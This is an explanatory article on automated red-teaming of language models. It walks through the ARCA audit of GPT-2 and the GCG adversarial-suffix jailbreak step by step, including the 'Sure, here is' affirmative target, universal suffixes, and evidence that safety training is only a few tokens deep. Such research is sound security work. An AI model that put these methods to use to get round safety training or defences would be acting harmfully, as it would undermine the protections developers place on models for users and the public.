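# Automated red-teaming of language models by discrete optimisation: what it finds, what it misses and what it costs

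## Red-teaming as a search over text

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. For a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this means looking for inputs that lead the model to produce what its developer tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or a stranger's private data. People can write these inputs by hand. A program can also search for them by changing a string of text piece by piece and keeping the changes that make the unwanted output more likely. This is a form of discrete optimisation, a search for the best choice among separate options rather than along a continuous range.

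Finding a string that works proves that the model has a flaw, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it has none. A good deal of the research since 2023 concerns how much a failed search can show.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course, "undoubtedly" is a single token, but "bestest" and "beeaaaach" each take several.

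Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

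Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all", adds it to the input and repeats the calculation for the next position. The same input therefore always gives the same output. Chatbots more often sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. Before softmax, the software can divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding, while a high one makes the probabilities more equal. The probability of "all" is 0.95 at temperature 0.1 and 0.27 at temperature 10.

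The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view. If "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, then "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products like this soon become tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an output o of n tokens,

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + … + log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁).

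The same sum with its sign reversed is the usual loss, which the search is designed to lower. The loss for "all the" is about 1.08. A tester who wants a model to answer an unrelated question with "The teapot is blue" computes the loss of that sentence under one input after another. The loss approaches zero as the sentence's probability approaches one.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point out that greedy decoding must produce an output once the probability of the whole output exceeds one half. Each token's probability is at least as high as the product, so it also exceeds one half, and no other token can be more likely at that step. In practice, greedy decoding often produces the output at a much lower probability. In the toy example, "All the" is the greedy output at 0.34.

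### Testing by hand, and the case for automating it

Manual red-teaming usually means paying people to write hostile prompts. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) says developers typically hire annotators from diverse groups, and calls this slow and costly but a source of valuable data. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from one such effort with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The harmful replies in that collection range from plainly offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

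The two complaints about manual testing are its cost and its limited coverage. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and took it offline after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the case to argue for automated testing alongside manual testing. Jones and colleagues add that the failures with the worst consequences, such as a future system emptying bank accounts, may be too rare for a tester to find by chance, and that the prompts that cause them can be too counterintuitive for anyone to think of.

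Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. They gave it the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million continuations. They then put each question to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran a classifier over the replies. The classifier marked 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Further training of the question-writing model raised the share above 40% but made its questions less varied. The word "invisible" now appeared in 78% of them, and most of these were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

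These were fluent questions that a user might ask. Discrete optimisation can instead change the tokens directly, whether or not the result reads as language.

The attacker in such tests may be the user or a third party. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party has hidden instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email that an AI assistant opens while sorting an inbox. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly seek content that is harmful to the public, while injections harm particular people by stealing their data, deleting their files or sending messages in their name. A jailbreaker has no need for stealth, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*.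 A third party may have to search within tighter limits on what the text can look like, because gibberish stands out in an email.

### Why the search is hard

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, breaks automated red-teaming into a state space (the strings that the program may try), a goal, and an operation that produces the next candidate from the current one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, the state space contains 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to test exhaustively. The newer model Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 248,320 entries, according to the tutorial *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, which raises the count to roughly 10¹⁰⁸. GCG, the best-known algorithm of this type, tries about 256,000 strings in a standard run.

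A large search space does not necessarily make a search difficult. A small photograph has far more than 10⁹⁰ possible versions, yet attacks on image models are easy. It helps that a pixel can become very slightly brighter. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if the input changed slightly, moves every pixel a little in the favourable direction, and repeats. Tokens cannot be adjusted by small amounts. The program must swap one token for another, and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour a long way in directions that are hard to predict. Gradients still indicate which swaps might help, but the program has to test each candidate to find out. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) notes that an attacker also cannot hide the changes, because text has no equivalent of the invisible alterations that fool image classifiers.

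Carlini and colleagues attacked models by optimising text and by optimising pictures. Their text searches could change up to 30 tokens in a conversation with Vicuna, an open chat model whose training discouraged toxic replies. The best search made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic phrase in 8% of cases. They then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, two of which pass the picture to Vicuna. Optimising the picture succeeded in every case within 500 steps.

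### Access, judges and success rates

The attack on pictures needed white-box access, meaning that the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two cases, since some services return token probabilities along with the text and others return only the text. A tester who sees probabilities can still compute a loss and compare candidates, but can't use a gradient to find them. A tester who sees only text can try a string and read the reply, or search on an open model and hope for transfer, which means that an input found on one model also works on another.

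The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tested behaviours, for which the attacker obtained the unwanted output. The judge of success can be a person, another model or a simple rule. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of some thirty phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and counts forbidden help as a failure if the reply also calls it illegal.

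*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success rate depends on such choices. If the judge never errs and each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that credited one method with the best of 392 replies to each request and gave its rival a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests from another study to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model with no attack, drawing 50 replies to each at a high temperature. They counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

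A judge that makes errors can make equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes, the expected measured rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 0.5 for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Values of t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the first model, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second, produce these rates. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also warns that a rate from one session may not reproduce in the next, because chatbots sample their replies.

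### Attackers who read the reply

Many developers test a defence by static evaluation, using a set of attacks that does not change in response to the defence. This takes few resources, is easy to repeat and gives a baseline. But it does not test the defence against an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that such an attacker can learn where the defence fails. An adaptive attacker changes method after learning how the defence works or responds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one adaptive attacker, an AI agent, eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself.

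Attackers differ in how much they know about a defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know that a filter exists but not its rule, and those who know the rule and can optimise against the whole system. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the filter only against unaware attackers. The paper does not claim that the filter withstands attackers who know the rule, and few papers on defences are so plain about this limit.

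Security engineers judge a defence by how well it withstands the strongest attacker who knows its design. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Engineers call a defence "security through obscurity" if it works only while its design stays secret. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind says it uses adaptive testing to avoid this.

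A defence that makes attacks more expensive is arguably useful, since real attackers have budgets. Nasr and colleagues accept that some security, including cryptography, depends on how much computation an attack needs, but they do not extend this to a defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can overcome in a day. Their argument is fair, but it leaves open how much harder a given defence makes an attack, which they say they did not set out to measure.

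### What a failed search leaves open

If a search finds an input that produces the unwanted output, and the judge is right about the output, then the flaw exists. This does not establish how often users would run into the flaw or how much harm it would do. If the search finds nothing, that result alone does not show whether the model is robust or the search is weak.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to test whether optimisation algorithms can find strings that are known to exist. They placed a very large number of different token strings in front of short openings from Wikipedia and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", the next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the text before it opens a bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. They chose rare outcomes of this kind, with a probability of one in a million, as targets. Brute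 force had already found a string that worked for every target, so each problem had a solution. They then ran two optimisation algorithms on the same problems. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

Perez and colleagues describe a test that finds no failures as evidence of low risk on the kind of inputs tested. If half a million randomly sampled questions produced no failures, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about six in a million for questions from the same source. The bound does not apply to attackers, who do not draw their inputs from that source. Exhaustive search can prove that no string works, but only where the search space is tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, two free positions allow about a billion strings, which a computer can get through, but each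 further position multiplies the work by 32,000.

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better algorithm might succeed against chat models where the existing ones had failed. The following month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. The earlier searches had succeeded at most 8% of the time on different tasks, but Vicuna was just as vulnerable before GCG was published.

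## Searching for prompts and outputs together: the 2023 audit of GPT-2

ARCA, the better of the two algorithms that Carlini and colleagues tried on their GPT-2 problems, began as a tool for auditing models rather than attacking chatbots. Jones and colleagues presented it at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning as a way to look for failures that a developer can describe but has no examples of. For instance, a developer may worry that a model will continue French text in English, without knowing which French text would cause this or what the English would be, so ARCA searches for the prompt and the output together.

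### The auditing objective

The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that scores any pair of a prompt x and an output o, and should give high scores to examples of the unwanted behaviour. To find French prompts that produce English outputs, the auditor uses φ(x, o) = French(x) + English(o), where a language-identification program computes both terms. To look for one particular output, the auditor can set φ to 1 when o is that output and to 0 otherwise.

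A high score is not enough, since anyone can write down a French prompt and an English continuation. The model also has to produce the continuation. If f(x) is the output that greedy decoding gives for the prompt x, the problem is

maximise φ(x, o) over all x and o, subject to f(x) = o.

The constraint gives a search very little to work with. A pair either meets it or does not, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless case. Greedy decoding also picks the top token at each step, and that operation has no useful gradient. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a reward for probable outputs:

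maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The number λ sets the weight of the model's probability relative to φ. The term log p(o | x) is the usual loss with its sign reversed. The program uses this relaxed objective to choose tokens, but reports success only when the pair meets the original constraint and φ passes a threshold. For every pair it returns as a solution, the model therefore produces that output from that prompt under greedy decoding.

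Since the prompt determines the output, an auditor could maximise φ(x, f(x)) over prompts alone. This search is difficult because many changes to a prompt either leave the output unchanged or produce one no closer to the target. When the output o is also a variable, the program can first put an English word into o and then look for prompt tokens that make the model more likely to write that word.

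### Ranking swaps by their gradients

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A program that used exact scoring to find the best token for one position would have to evaluate the model on every one of them, then repeat the process for the next position. ARCA's predecessors used gradients to shorten the list of candidates.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for a program that sorts news stories by topic and reads them one character at a time. Such a program represents a character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that character's place. Swapping the character a for b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If J is the loss, the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

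change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

One forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. The attacker here wants to raise the loss, because it measures the classifier's error. In one example, the classifier labelled a story about the centenary of Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

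The estimate treats the loss as a straight line from one character to the other. Real losses curve, so the estimate can be wrong.

The same idea works for tokens. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, estimated the effect of a swap as

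change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The old embedding is the same for every candidate, so ranking the whole vocabulary takes only the products e_new · ∇L, which are cheaper to compute than one run of the model. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over many examples because they wanted short strings that would work in front of any input. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

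Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate to shortlist k tokens, ran the model on each and kept the best. They wanted to find out what models had already learned, not to make them fail, so they searched for words that turn a task into filling in a blank. With the handwritten prompt "this movie was", followed by a blank, the model RoBERTa classified 85.2% of film reviews correctly. The prompt found by the search, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", raised this to 91.4%.

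*ADAPT* (2026) compares the estimates behind the shortlist with real changes in the loss, using GCG's version of the estimate on a different task, finding text that strongly activates chosen features inside a model. Swaps near the top of the ranking account for a disproportionate share of the improvements. But improvements are almost equally common throughout the middle of the ranking, so many good swaps have no favourable gradient. The estimate also overrates certain common tokens and consistently underrates others. A search that relies on this shortlist may therefore fail even when a single swap would have helped.

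*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, which keeps a probability for every vocabulary token at every position instead of swapping tokens. At each position, the model receives an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, instead of a single token's embedding. Ordinary gradient descent works because the probabilities can change by small amounts. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise so that each average resembles the draw of a single token, and lowering a temperature setting makes the resemblance closer. Further terms in the loss reward fluent text and text that keeps the original meaning.

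This worked well against classifiers, cutting one model's accuracy at sorting news from 95.1% to 2.5%. But the program must eventually pick real tokens, and a blend may fool the model even when no corresponding string of real tokens does. Guo and colleagues therefore draw samples until one succeeds or they reach a limit.

### How ARCA chooses a token

ARCA stands for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. Coordinate ascent means improving one position at a time while the others stay fixed. ARCA starts from random tokens, goes through each position in the prompt and then in the output, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

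Suppose that it is choosing a token v for position i in an output of n tokens. The log-probability of the output splits in two:

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v).

The first term covers the output up to and including v, and the second covers everything after v.

A gradient taken at v contains no information about the first term, because the model computes the probability of v from the tokens before it. The model uses the embedding of v only as input for predicting later tokens. If v is the last token of the output, there are no later tokens, so the gradient of log p(o | x) is exactly zero. AutoPrompt then ranks candidates for that position by φ alone, whether or not the model would ever write the tokens that φ favours.

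ARCA computes the first term exactly, using a single forward pass that gives the probability of every possible v. It uses the gradient estimate only for the second term and φ, and φ needs no estimate if the auditor can work out its value for every token in advance.

In one pair from the audit, GPT-2 continued the French prompt "lieu latitude faire" with "to the people". The invented figures below show how ARCA would choose the last word with the prompt and "to the" in place and λ = 1. The English score is the logarithm of the probability that the word is English.

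| Candidate | English score | Log-probability under the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | log 0.95 = −0.05 | log 0.1 = −2.30 | −2.35 |
| roi (French for "king") | log 0.05 = −3.00 | log 0.02 = −3.91 | −6.91 |
| teapot | log 0.97 = −0.03 | log 0.000001 = −13.82 | −13.85 |

A ranking by English score alone puts "teapot" first. With the model's probability included, "people" wins easily.

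Prompt tokens are a different matter. They all come before the output, so nothing splits off for exact calculation and the program has to rely on gradients. To replace "latitude", ARCA puts 32 random tokens v₁, …, v₃₂ in its place, computes the gradient of the relaxed objective g at each, and averages:

estimated score of v = (1/32) Σⱼ e_v · ∇g(vⱼ), plus a constant that is the same for every v.

HotFlip and AutoPrompt take one gradient, at the current token. A linear estimate gets worse with distance from that token, and most of the vocabulary is far from any one token. ARCA averages 32 gradients taken at scattered points, which Jones and colleagues conjecture gives a less noisy estimate and a better fit across the whole vocabulary. The 32 gradients fit into one batch, so computing them adds little time. ARCA averages in the same way when it estimates the second term for an output token.

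The program then takes the 32 highest-ranked tokens, computes the relaxed objective exactly for each, and inserts the best one. The search stops if greedy decoding now gives the desired output and φ is high enough. With three prompt tokens and three output tokens, a full run scores at most 50 × 6 × 32 = 9,600 candidates exactly, out of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible pairs.

### Results when the output is fixed

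Jones and colleagues audited two models that simply continue text, GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Their first experiments fixed the output and searched only for a prompt that would produce it, a task they call reversing the model.

One set of targets came from online comments that at least half of the human annotators had labelled toxic. It contained 68 outputs of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. The prompts had two to eight tokens, and each algorithm got five attempts per output from different random starts. ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA, and its relative lead was largest on the longer outputs. But on three-token outputs, every algorithm failed more often than it succeeded, and GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-2.

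Some of these outputs may be impossible to produce by greedy decoding from any prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore report a second success rate, calculated only over the outputs that at least one run of any algorithm produced. For three-token outputs on GPT-2, this rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. It is a fair way to compare the three algorithms, but it is weak evidence about the model, because it leaves out outputs that the model can produce but none of the algorithms found. There could be many of these, since ARCA later failed on most of the problems that Carlini and colleagues knew to be solvable.

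The other targets were the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. The table gives average success rates across prompt lengths, first with any tokens allowed in the prompt and then with lowercase tokens only.

| | GPT-2, any | GPT-2, lowercase | GPT-J, any | GPT-J, lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |

GBDA never got above 5%. With the output fixed, ARCA's exact term doesn't affect the ranking, so its whole lead over AutoPrompt comes from averaging gradients. On the toxic comments, ARCA's successful searches for three-token outputs took 11.5 seconds on average on a single graphics processor, while GBDA took 20.4 seconds whatever the output length.

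The search only looks for a prompt that makes GPT-2 produce a given senator's name, so a person must still decide whether the result reveals a flaw. GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas, which is plainly a mistake. It continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who held that office until 2019, and Jones and colleagues count this as an error about time. They put "Obama challenger", which led to "Mitt Romney", in the same category, though Romney did run against Obama.

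Despite GBDA's poor results, later work suggests that continuous methods can succeed at this kind of search. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) credits Jones and colleagues as the first to propose auditing a language model by working back from its output. Its own algorithm, SODA, also optimises a blend of tokens, but without GBDA's sampling noise. SODA pulls the values towards zero at each step and periodically resets the optimiser or starts afresh. On a small model with 33 million parameters, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens, four times the rate of the next-best method in a comparison that included ARCA and GCG.

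SODA had more information than ARCA did in the audit, because it had access to the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary at each step of the output. For prompts of at most three tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, its success rate was 94.1% with all these scores and 16.7% with the text alone. The drop is partly because different prompts can produce the same text, which doesn't matter to an auditor who will accept any prompt that works.

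### Results when the output is free

In the next experiments, the auditor specified the kind of output to find but not its exact words. One search looked for toxic outputs from prompts that contained no toxic words. A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01 and at least one output token had one above 0.5. ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models across 200 random starts for each combination of prompt and output lengths, while AutoPrompt never found any.

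The zero gradient explains the difference, because AutoPrompt's shortlist of output tokens accounts for each token's effect on later tokens and its score under φ, but not for how likely the model is to write it after the preceding tokens. ARCA also did better in the searches for French or German prompts with English continuations. It found some and AutoPrompt found none, although ARCA failed more often than in the search for toxic outputs.

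Searching over outputs is most useful when nobody can list the failures beforehand. Jones and colleagues fixed the start of the prompt as a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a", and used the program to search for the rest of the prompt and the whole output. It returned hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about famous people, including false accusations of crimes. A tester who searched for each insult on a fixed list could have missed these accusations because they were not on the list. Perez and colleagues' question-writing model can also find unforeseen failures, but it finds rare ones only by chance.

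### Other models and other positions

To test whether the prompts would work on another model, Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce two-token toxic comments and gave them to a version of the larger GPT-3. It produced the same comment for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. The researchers read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic.

This is weak evidence of transfer. The study has no comparison group, such as GPT-3's outputs for other prompts in a similar style. The experiment did not require the prompts to be harmless, and many contained insults or swear words, so GPT-3 might well have continued them with similar language without sharing any particular flaw with GPT-2.

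The audit also assumed that the attacker controls the text immediately before the output. Chatbot software inserts markers between the user's message and the reply, and the attacker cannot change them. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA under this restriction. When ARCA's tokens came after the user's question, it obtained the chosen toxic phrase from GPT-2 in 84% of cases and from LLaMA, a model with no explicit training against toxic output, in 61%. When they came before the question, the rate fell to 67% for GPT-2 and 2% for LLaMA. Vicuna's low rates in both positions may be partly due to its safety training, but the result for LLaMA shows that ARCA can fail badly even on a model without such training.

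### When the objective is wrong

A search maximises a score that only approximates the behaviour the auditor wants to find. Jones and colleagues first used a neural network that rates whole passages for toxicity, but ARCA found non-toxic text that the network rated as highly toxic. They replaced it with a simpler score that looks up a toxicity value for each token and adds up the logarithms. This score is harder to exploit and quick to compute, but it ignores context, so it cannot detect an insult made up of ordinary words.

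Copying was also a problem, because the easiest way to make a model write a name is often to put the name in the prompt. Jones and colleagues banned tokens that appeared in both prompt and output, then had to extend the ban to near copies that differed only in an ending or a capital letter. They tried lowercase prompts for the senators because many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalised words. To get more readable prompts, they added a term to the search objective that rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, and fixed the opening words to a phrase such as "She said".

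The language experiment needed more corrections than it received. It also scores tokens one at a time, and its German prompts include "bis albeit", although "albeit" is an English word. GPT-2 continued that prompt with "the most common". The French prompts often use "tenant", "chef", "affluent", "latitude" and "lieu", which are all also English words, and some include "DHS", the abbreviation for a US government department. In "lieu latitude faire", only "faire" is distinctively French. Jones and colleagues concede that some prompts are ungrammatical or lack spaces, but maintain that they show the language changing abruptly. The search met its objective by finding words that the language program labelled as French or German, but in many cases GPT-2 may have been continuing broken English in English.

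Jones and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter less in an audit than in a filter that blocks outputs during use. A filter that wrongly flags harmless text withholds it from users, and can do so more often for some groups than for others. In an audit, a person can discard the false alarms. An audit can also reveal a type of failure even if φ detects only some instances of it, whereas a filter would let the undetected instances through. This argument holds as long as false alarms are a minority. But an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring text, so if text that fools the classifier scores higher than real failures, the search may return little else.

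## The adversarial suffix: greedy coordinate gradient against chat models

An auditor who uses ARCA has to write a score for the unwanted behaviour, and the optimiser then exploits any errors in that score. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem for one kind of failure, in which a chat model complies with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Their search only tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, so it needs no score for harmful text.

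Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a string of 20 tokens, called the adversarial suffix. Both go into the chat template after the developer's instructions and before the markers that open the model's reply.

### Why the target is "Sure, here is"

A tester could choose a complete forbidden answer as the target and search for a suffix that makes the model write it. But a request has many possible answers, and the model may be very unlikely to write the tester's version. A suffix that fits one answer is also little use for other requests. Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening instead, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For a model whose developer had trained it never to describe teapots, the request might be "Describe a teapot" and the target "Sure, here is a description of a teapot". The loss covers only this opening:

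L = −log p(target | input),

where the input includes the template, the request and the suffix. The rest of the reply is left open, in the expectation that a model that has started to comply will continue.

The target restates the request to keep the search from replacing it with a harmless one. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search could find a suffix that withdraws the request and asks for a joke, and the model would answer "Sure" and tell one.

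A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave a reason why a few opening words have so much influence. The paper compared chat models' next-token probabilities with those of the base models they were trained from, at each position of a harmful answer. The gap was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had apparently taught the models to open with a refusal and changed little else. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

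This comparison is correlational, but Qi and colleagues also changed the openings directly and found causal evidence that the opening largely determines what follows. The base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. They also made the chat models' replies begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

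Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train models. People who write example replies do not naturally begin a forbidden answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening for the training to penalise. When they trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, it became more robust to several attacks, including adversarial suffixes. Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the effect of safety training in current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens, and proposes moving that effect to an explicit assessment that the model writes before it answers.

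### The algorithm, and one step worked through

GCG starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. It then repeats four operations, 500 times in the original experiments.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. As in HotFlip, this gives an estimated change in the loss for every possible swap.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative estimates. Zou and colleagues set k to 256, so the 20 positions together offer 5,120 swaps.
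3. Make a batch of B new suffixes, with B set to 512. Each one copies the current suffix and changes a single token. The program picks the position at random, then picks a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch, compute each loss exactly, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at each step, and the batch contains fewer than one in a thousand of them. It doesn't include the current suffix, so the loss rises if every candidate is worse. Testers therefore usually use the suffix with the lowest loss from any step rather than the final one.

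A toy example with invented numbers shows what the exact scoring adds. Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens: the exclamation mark, "colour", "tea", "say", "moon" and "seven". The suffix has two positions, both holding exclamation marks, and the target is "The teapot is blue". The target's loss is 6.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.25%. With k = 3, the gradient shortlists "colour", "tea" and "say" at both positions. With B = 4, the program draws four of these six swaps.

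| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| "colour" in position 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| "say" in position 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| "tea" in position 1 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| "tea" in position 2 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

The gradient ranks "colour" above "say", but exact scoring reverses that order. GCG puts "say" in position 2, which raises the probability of the target to about 2%. Choosing by gradient alone would have selected "colour" and given a probability of about 0.4%.

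Exact scoring can't rescue a good swap that the gradient has kept off the shortlist.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in how it chooses positions. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests the whole batch there, while GCG spreads the batch over all positions. In the toy example, AutoPrompt would have missed the best swap if it had picked position 1. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor and its effect surprisingly large. They gave both algorithms the same k and B, but a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows at most 256 different suffixes, which is half a batch. Part of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct strings.

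### One suffix for many requests and several models

A search for one request may produce a suffix that works on that request alone. To find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues gave each of 25 harmful requests its own affirmative target and minimised the sum of the losses:

L(suffix) = L₁(request₁ + suffix) + … + L₂₅(request₂₅ + suffix).

The program clips each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients up in the same way to make the shortlists. It starts with one of the 25 requests and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

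The sum can also run over several models. If the models divide text into the same tokens, their gradients have entries for the same vocabulary items, so the program can add them. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on both of these and two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. With 25 requests and four models, scoring one candidate suffix takes 100 loss calculations.

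### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2 in 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test the algorithm. It has 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and 500 harmful requests. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model writes the exact text, while an attack on a request succeeds if the reply makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which people sometimes had to judge. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter models on 100 strings or requests per test.

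| | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Requests, with a suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| New requests, with one universal suffix | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The comparison also included GBDA and PEZ. PEZ adjusts embeddings continuously but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Neither method produced any of the exact strings or succeeded on more than 11% of requests.

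On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG in both tests with requests. AutoPrompt dates from 2020 and reached 95% with the affirmative target, so the target seems to account for much of the jump from the 8% that Carlini and colleagues had reached on a different task. GCG had a larger advantage on Llama 2 and on the exact strings, where an affirmative opening doesn't help.

The universal suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of requests that were not part of the search, while suffixes made for individual requests worked on 56%. A search over 25 requests uses more computation at each step and favours suffixes that do not depend on the wording of any one request. Even so, a failed search does not show that no working suffix exists. GCG failed on 44% of requests when it searched for each one separately, although a single string would have worked on most requests of this kind.

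### Transfer to commercial models

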